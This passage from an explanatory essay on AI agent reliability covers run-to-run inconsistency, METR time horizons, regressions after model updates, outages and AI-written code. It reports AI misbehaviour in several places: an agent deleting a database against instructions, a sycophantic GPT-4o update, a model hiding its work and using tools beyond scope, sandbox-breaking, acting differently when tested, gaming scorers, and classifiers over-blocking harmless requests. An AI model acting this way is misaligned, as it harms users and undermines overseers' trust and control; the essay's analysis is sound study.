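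They attribute this to the arithmetic. Computers round each result, so the order of additions can change a total. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, while adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 gives 101. The order can depend on how many other people's requests the server is processing. The difference is usually harmless, but when two options have nearly equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and everything the model does next builds on that choice.

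In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six set-ups of a coding agent ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Runs of the same task tended to diverge within the first few percent of the text. The researchers calculated that detecting a 2-point gain in the success rate takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Developers who compare models on one run each can easily mistake luck for progress. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), single-run comparisons of four models ranked them in a different order 29 percent of the time.

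Rounding can make runs diverge, but it doesn't explain why this affects the outcome of some tasks and not others. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents are less consistent when a problem can be solved in several ways. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Even small differences in approach can matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that used the same tools in the same order on two runs but gave them different values.

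Agents sometimes skip a step that they complete on other runs of the same task. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, three times each. When a model failed after skipping a required step, it had usually completed that step in at least one of its other two attempts. About 31 percent of model-task pairs had both successes and failures. The best model handled 53 percent of the emergencies correctly in all three attempts, while aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures less than once in a billion hours.

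Mixed results are most common on tasks that an agent can only just do. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning and optimisation problems, one agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 every time. By contrast, 87 percent of the pairings in *ContractBench* (2026) gave the same result on every run, and most of the variation came from eight tasks that depended on timing. Some of the consistent pairings failed every time, so the 87 percent figure is weaker evidence of dependability than it looks.

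Training may also play a part. If a developer rewards a model for its average score, a model that always fails on the same tasks gets the same reward as one that fails equally often at random, so the reward doesn't push training towards consistency. Rabanser and colleagues think developers probably trained models for calibration and rule-following, which improved, but may not yet have trained them for consistency. They can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. If they are right, consistency could improve quickly once developers train for it.

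Agents can also be inconsistent across different jobs of the same type. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on sets of ten different cases of the same kind of office task. The agent based on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 77 percent of single cases and got all ten right 45.5 percent of the time. The agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 78.5 percent of single cases but got all ten right only 33.3 percent of the time. The GPT-5.4 agent was therefore the better choice for anyone who needed a whole batch done correctly, despite its slightly lower average.

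### When a person checks the work

An agent with a low success rate can be useful if somebody checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues call this augmentation, as opposed to automation, where the agent's output is final. They say coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because people review the output. A programmer who reads a bad suggestion deletes it and loses a few minutes.

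The arithmetic of checking explains why modest success rates are enough. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, checking the agent's version takes 10, and the person redoes the job whenever the agent gets it wrong. If the agent succeeds half the time, the average job takes 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes, which saves a third of the work. In general, an agent saves time when

its success rate > time to check ÷ time to do the job.

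Here the agent has to succeed more than one time in six, or more than five times in six if checking takes 50 minutes. Agents are therefore most useful for tasks whose answers are hard to produce but easy to check.

This calculation assumes that the person notices every error. If an agent fails 10 percent of the time and its reviewer misses one error in ten, 1 percent of its output will be errors the reviewer missed. Reviewers may also pay less attention as failures become rarer, and the safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash was looking at a phone.

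When nobody reviews an agent's work, every failure affects someone. An agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day with a 90 percent success rate makes 1,000 mistakes a day. Reducing that to ten requires a 99.9 percent success rate, which is two more of Karpathy's nines. Some mistakes also can't be undone by repeating the task. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had explicitly forbidden such changes.

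Many companies would like an agent to finish the jobs it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Of the properties Rabanser and colleagues measured, this depends most on discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures. If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of jobs and has perfect discrimination, the company can automate those 80 percent without error. With a discrimination score of 0.57, like that of the most accurate agent on GAIA, the jobs the agent is most confident about would contain almost as large a share of failures as the rest.

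## How long a task AI completes at 50, 80 and 99 percent success

An agent's failure rate on a fixed job tends to fall as models improve. The longest record of this comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which introduced a measure of AI ability based on task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. Comparing the two horizons over several years shows whether the length of tasks AI can complete dependably has grown as fast as the length of those it completes only half the time.

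### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, usually about four people for each, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program.

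METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the agent's ability and β is how steeply success falls with task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero. At the 80 percent horizon the odds of success are four to one, so the right-hand side equals the natural logarithm of 4.

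Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent. On the curve through those two points, the odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long. They are about four to one at 15 minutes, one to one at an hour and one to two at two hours.

A horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times are new to each task, like new hires, so an employee who knows the work would be quicker. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

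### Horizons and doubling times

Between 2019 and early 2025 the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, quotes both figures with a margin of error of about 40 days. This match is the strongest evidence that reliability rises with capability. On a curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on a task of any given length. An agent that fails one run in five would fail one in nine after one doubling and one in 17 after two.

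The pace has since quickened. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days on its enlarged task suite, compared with 109 days on the old one. METR's next major update, in November 2026, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in this update, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

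A model with a long 50 percent horizon does not always have a long 80 percent horizon. Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was unusually long for its time, but its 80 percent horizon was average.

Error bars widened greatly as models became too capable for the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks. Only 19 of the software tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. So few failures are not enough to estimate precisely the task length at which the model would fail half the time. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours on this suite was unreliable. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),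 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, says in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Horizon estimates also depend on the analysis. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon.

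METR publishes no 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble those at 50 and 80 percent, but it has not measured this. By the rule of three, showing a 99.9 percent success rate takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. These should be on different tasks, because repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. Timing four people on each of 3,000 ten-hour tasks would take 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work, so a 99.9 percent horizon for long tasks has to be calculated from a formula.

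### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the simplest such formula in 2025. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, however much of the task it has already done. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so an agent's 50 percent horizon works like a half-life:

success rate = 2^(−length ÷ half-life)

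When a task consists of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing two in a row, which is why it can't do 16-hour tasks as reliably.

Solving the formula for length gives

length = half-life × log₂(1 ÷ success rate).

For a half-life of 10 hours and a success rate of 80 percent, the logarithm is 0.322, so the task length is 3.2 hours. The table gives the task length at other success rates and shows how long each would take to reach 10 hours if it doubled every 7 months, the old pace, or every 3.6 months, the recent pace.

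| Success rate | Horizon now | Doublings to reach 10 hours | Months at the old pace | Months at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.6 | 11 | 6 |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 2.7 | 19 | 10 |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 6.1 | 43 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 9.4 | 66 | 34 |

An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks can therefore reach 99.9 percent success only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Reaching 99.9 percent on ten-hour tasks would take about five and a half years at the old pace and a little under three at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Each additional nine of reliability takes another 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent pace.

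This resembles Karpathy's march of nines, except that each nine takes the same calendar time instead of the same amount of work. That is a much better prospect than in debugging, where each gain in reliability took more testing than the last. But the pace depends partly on ever larger training runs, and the doublings would probably slow down if those runs stopped growing.

### Why agents don't fail at a constant rate

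Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = 2^(−(length ÷ half-life)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate is highest at the start and falls as the agent works. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6. These values changed little over the years, and progress came from longer half-lives.

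With *k* at 0.6, the agent with a 10-hour half-life has an 80 percent horizon of 1.5 hours, and its 99 percent horizon drops from 8.7 minutes to 31 seconds. Bringing the 99.9 percent horizon to 10 hours takes 15.7 doublings, or 4.7 years at the recent pace, instead of 9.4 doublings. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than this formula, but the logistic curve gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. We cannot tell from the data which is right, because the curves differ mainly at very short and very long tasks, where there are few measurements.

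The failure rate may fall during a task because agents repair some of their errors. An agent that makes one error an hour on average but fixes nine in ten fails only once in ten hours, so better checking can lengthen its half-life tenfold even if it makes just as many errors. But repair makes the rate fall during a task only if the agent gets better at it along the way, for example by building up tests that catch errors.

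People seem to handle longer tasks better than AI does. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. Hamilton's value of *k* for people is 0.37. Part of this effect may come from differences in the testers' skill, because a mixed group's average failure rate falls over time even if each person's rate is constant.

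Differences among tasks have the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on familiar work and one hour on unfamiliar work, and half its tasks are of each kind. Its overall success rate falls to 50 percent at about five hours. It completes 35 percent of 50-hour tasks, nearly all of them familiar, while an agent with a single half-life of five hours would have almost no chance. But it fails 2.8 percent of five-minute tasks, compared with 1.2 percent for the agent with the single half-life.

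METR's results show much of this sorting. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs of all 26 AI systems had been independent, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. As in repeated runs of other agents, many failures recur on the same tasks.

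Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They did not dispute the exponential trend.

An agent will fail some tasks however short they are. Suppose 15 percent of the requests an agent receives are impossible for it, perhaps because it lacks access to a file. If its half-life on the others is 10 hours, its 50 percent horizon drops from 10 hours to 7.7, and its 80 percent horizon drops from 3.2 hours to 52 minutes. It has no 99 percent horizon, because its success rate can't exceed 85 percent until somebody grants the access, however long its half-life becomes.

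### Outside the test suite

The most important evidence that a long time horizon doesn't imply reliability comes from ordinary jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge more than 17,000 AI responses to over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. A response succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate only from 60 percent to about 52 percent.

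The horizon in these jobs doubled every 3.8 months, about as fast as METR's, but the failure rate at any given length took 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. Both can be true because success hardly changes with task length, so a small improvement moves the 50 percent point a long way. Going from 50 percent failures to 1 percent takes 5.6 halvings, or 14 to 18 years at that pace. It would take about two years if success fell with length as steeply as it does for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

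For a particular job, the length of task AI can complete at each success rate depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and Mertens and colleagues found that this varied widely between occupations. Their study covers models only up to late 2025. Some rejections may also reflect a judge's taste, which would make success fall less steeply with length, since a fussy manager can reject a short memo as easily as a long report.

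Figures from inside AI companies are also well below the benchmark estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for the best models on 1 September 2026. Data on real use imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Even for the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons in use. Impossible requests probably explain some of the gap, as the earlier arithmetic suggests, and real instructions are often vague.

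Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. METR reported a similar divide in its November update. Models kept improving on tasks where a program could check the answer, but METR's staff judged that none of the new AI-designed evaluations were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

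### Longer tasks, same failure rate

People who use AI every day may see none of this improvement, because they give better models harder work. Suppose a programmer gives 20-minute tasks to an agent with a half-life of one hour. By Ord's original formula, it succeeds 79 percent of the time. If the half-life doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches ten hours after a year, and the programmer now assigns tasks of 3 hours and 20 minutes. The success rate is still 79 percent, but on the original 20-minute tasks the failure rate would have fallen from 21 percent to 2.3 percent.

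OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers delegated longer and higher-level work to coding agents as the year went on. Success rates on tasks of a given length also generally rose between January and July. Both trends relied on people, since more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI system classified the outcomes, and the figures exclude those that were unclear.

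Even if the failure rate stays the same, each failure can also waste more work as tasks get longer. The programmer who used to lose a 20-minute task now loses more than three hours of work, and errors are usually harder to find in longer work. But the agent also completes ten times as much work between failures. Companies can have fewer failures instead if they keep the tasks the same. For example, an airline that uses a newer model only for the refund requests it already automated will have fewer failures, as long as those requests resemble the tasks on which the model improved.

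## Updates that make deployed AI models worse

A newer AI model that does better on average can still fail on requests its predecessor handled, so an airline that moves its refund desk to one takes a risk. Programmers guard against such regressions in ordinary software by rerunning old tests, and when a test fails they can usually find the change that broke it. When an AI service regresses, its developers often can't find a faulty line to correct.

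### How a better model loses abilities

A programmer can change the overtime rule in a payroll program without changing the rest of the code. A language model stores everything it has learned in the same billions of numbers, and further training adjusts them together. Training that makes a model more careful about medical advice may therefore also make it vaguer about cooking.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat for each update. Companies then adjust its behaviour with shorter rounds of training. After an update, a model may therefore keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. A different prompt may bring the ability back, but the model has still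 become worse for users who depended on the original prompt.

Later rounds of training usually include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. If the developer adds a new source of scores, the older ones count for less, and the behavior they encouraged can get worse. The software that runs the finished model also changes, which can make answers worse even when the model's weights stay the same.

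Average accuracy hides all this. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 930.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent, yet 30 answers, or 3 percent of the total, newly fail. The regression rate is the share of formerly correct answers that turn wrong:

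regression rate = answers that went from right to wrong ÷ answers that used to be right.

Here the new model misses 30 of the 900 questions the old one got right, or 3.3 percent. With the same accuracies of 90 and 93 percent, that share could be as low as zero. It could also be as high as 7.8 percent (70 ÷ 900), if every error of the new model fell on a question the old one got right. Some of the 30 may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Running the old model twice shows how many answers change without an update.

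How much the 30 new failures matter depends on how the user had handled the old ones. A company that knew which 100 kinds of request the old model got wrong could send those to staff and automate the other 900 without error. After the update, the model gets 30 of those 900 wrong, and nobody is checking them. The company is better off than before only once it finds those 30, because then only 70 kinds of request need staff.

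### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions on the same questions. In the most startling result, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes it, the March version correctly identified 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers as prime, and the June version only 2.4 percent.

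In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the study were prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime), so either would score well on a test where its usual guess was always correct. They concluded that the behaviour had changed and that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability.

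Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, their later summary, reports that GPT-4 scored 84 percent in March and 51 percent in June, about what guessing would give. The March version therefore had some skill at the task, and the critics went too far in claiming that every version was equally bad.

The most likely explanation for the drop still supports the critics' main point. OpenAI seems to have changed how readily each model followed Chen and colleagues' instruction to think step by step, so the drop is weak evidence that GPT-4 could no longer do the arithmetic. To test whether 17,077 was prime, the March version of GPT-4 checked whether it was even, found its square root (about 131), listed the primes below that and looked for one that divides it. The instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 points in March but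 made no difference in June. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, went from no benefit in March to a gain of 15.8 points in June.

A change in a model's behaviour can matter as much as a lost ability. In the study's programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. A person copying the code would hardly notice, but a program that passed the answers straight to a compiler would break. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, the programmer Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought users were noticing flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more worried that OpenAI changed its models without documenting the changes, which made it hard to build dependable software on them.

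### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

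OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a trial liked it. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results. A test suite catches only the regressions that somebody thought to test for. This one was harder to catch than most because the trial measured whether users liked the model, and sycophancy can make them like it more.

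Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to the reports engineers write after an outage, and noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. That is a new version every two or three months, and each one could introduce a regression.

### Same model, worse answers

Anthropic's customers reported that its model, Claude, was giving worse answers in August and September 2025, and the company found three faults in the software that ran it. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

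The fault that affected the most people sent some requests to servers set up for a version of the model that can take in much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected under 1 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers then raised that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

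A wrong setting also made Claude insert stray characters into its answers, such as Thai or Chinese in English text, or break the syntax of its code. The remaining fault had been dormant. The servers choose each word from a list of the most likely candidates, and on one type of chip the best candidate could be missing from that list. Engineers had worked around a related problem the previous December. In August they installed what they thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in the compiler. Kernel developers are also familiar with fixes that expose older bugs.

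The three faults overlapped, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. Users therefore saw different symptoms at different times, and many saw none. Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

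These faults were easier to fix than sycophancy, because engineers could find each cause and correct it exactly, as they would in any program. But they were harder for customers to guard against, because the model itself had not changed. A customer who had carefully tested Claude Sonnet 4 in July had no reason to test it again in August.

### Regressions and repairs in 2026

The companies now publish much longer safety tests with each release, and these show both improvements and regressions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported gains in coding and mathematics, and mixed safety results compared with Mythos 5. The new model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", though it attributed the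 increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's models took a similar course in the same month. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI expected its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to be a large improvement, above all in work without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. But in internal tests the model hid what it had and hadn't done, and used outside tools and services beyond the scope of its task without asking.

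OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. This regression never reached customers, so it is the best evidence here that testing before release can work. It is also evidence that a new version can be more capable but behave worse than one only weeks older. An agent that works longer without help has more chances to exceed its instructions, and its owner is less likely to notice.

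Anthropic has sharply reduced one dangerous behaviour, its models' use of credentials or files from outside a sandbox (an enclosed environment meant to limit what a program can reach). In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used outside material in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent. The change did not make the model less capable. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known security flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

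Karpathy would count that fall as a little over one nine, gained within a year. I have two reservations about that gain. Opus 5.5 already stood at 3.3 percent, so most of the gain predates Mythos 5.2, and the last step may be noise. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its failure rate in real work could be higher than 3.1 percent. The rate could also be lower, since real sandboxes are not weakened on purpose.

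Safeguards outside the model can also cause regressions. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has classifiers, separate programs that block risky requests. When they block a question about cybersecurity, the customer gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8. If the question was harmless, that answer is weaker than the one Fable could have given. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. Most customers would count that as a large gain in reliability, although it involved the classifiers as much as the model.

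### How often the services are down

A service can also fail by not answering at all. Availability is the share of time a service works. A service with 99.9 percent availability is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and one with 99 percent is down for more than seven hours.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish incidents and recent uptime on their status pages. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) analyses such records for eight services. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover, and the failures of both companies' services followed weekly and monthly patterns. The records depend on what each provider chooses to call an incident, and they show a service as running even when its answers are bad.

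Ordinary software causes some of the worst outages of AI services. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours after engineers installed a new monitoring program. The program overloaded the system that controls OpenAI's servers. Earlier tests missed the problem because it appeared only in very large groups of machines. An outage of that length uses up half the downtime that a 99.9 percent uptime target allows in a year.

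Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted by an outage. If a service goes down twice a month for an hour each time, a ten-second question has about a 0.3 percent chance of meeting an outage, but a ten-hour job has about a 3 percent chance. An agent that saves its progress can resume, so an outage often delays the job without making it fail.

A customer can also switch to a second provider during an outage. If each provider is down 0.5 percent of the time and their outages are independent, both are down for about a minute a month. The outages may not be independent, because AI companies rent computers from some of the same cloud providers. The second provider's model will also behave differently, so the customer has to test both models to avoid a regression when it switches.

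### Pinned versions, test suites and staged release

Providers let developers pin a version by requesting a dated model by name, so that an update doesn't replace it without warning. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison only because OpenAI still offered both the March and June models. Pinning gives customers time to test the successor until the provider retires the old version. It doesn't protect against faults like Anthropic's, which affected models whose names and numbers had stayed the same.

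Before switching to an updated model, a careful customer runs a regression suite, a fixed set of its own past requests with known good answers, on both versions and inspects every answer that went from right to wrong. By the rule of three, a company needs about 300 randomly chosen tests to be 95 percent sure of catching an update that breaks 1 percent of its requests, and somebody must grade each one. A suite can therefore protect a refund desk at reasonable cost, but it can't confirm failure rates as low as aviation demands.

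Providers can look for rarer faults by releasing a model in stages. With 500 million weekly users, a fault that harms one user in a million harms about 500 people a week, and a release to 1 percent of users would reveal it after harming about five. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations and some days later to paying subscribers and developers. OpenAI did this mainly because the model is skilled at finding security flaws. Staging works when early users notice a fault and object to it, but GPT-4o's early users had enjoyed the flattery.

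OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff start using it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had already said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when the other scores were good. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on deception, and customers waited until November for GPT-6.2.

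## Software written and checked by AI

AI models write ordinary software, so their mistakes can end up in programs that contain no AI. They also review code, search it for faults and write proofs about it. Software may fall further behind hardware if AI writes code faster than anyone can check it. But AI could remove much of the lag by making code easy to check.

### How much more programmers produce

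*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. A later trial by METR, in early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down on projects they knew well. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes METR's description of the trial, in which sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had sped them up.

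METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and other developers refused to take part. The trial therefore probably missed the largest gains, and the true speedup is likely to be bigger.

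METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to Angels Den. The two measures can differ because making a chart in ten minutes instead of a day saves a day's worth of value only if the chart was worth a day's work. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and the first trial had shown that developers judge their own speed badly.

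Company records avoid that problem. He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90 percent of them.

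Developers could have met such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and they can't tell how much of it AI caused. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, though the gain in older ones could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so gains at most firms are likely to be smaller.

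More code does not bring a matching increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| | Output compared with no AI |
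|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think that people hold up the later stages, since somebody still has to review the changes and prepare each release. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. With equal weights for code and human effort, which I chose only for illustration, their formula becomes

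output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and human work both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and adding more code can't raise it beyond that unless people do more or AI takes over their part.

More new apps also appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the researchers examined. Perhaps many of the apps are poor, or people need longer to find the good ones.

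### Is the code worse?

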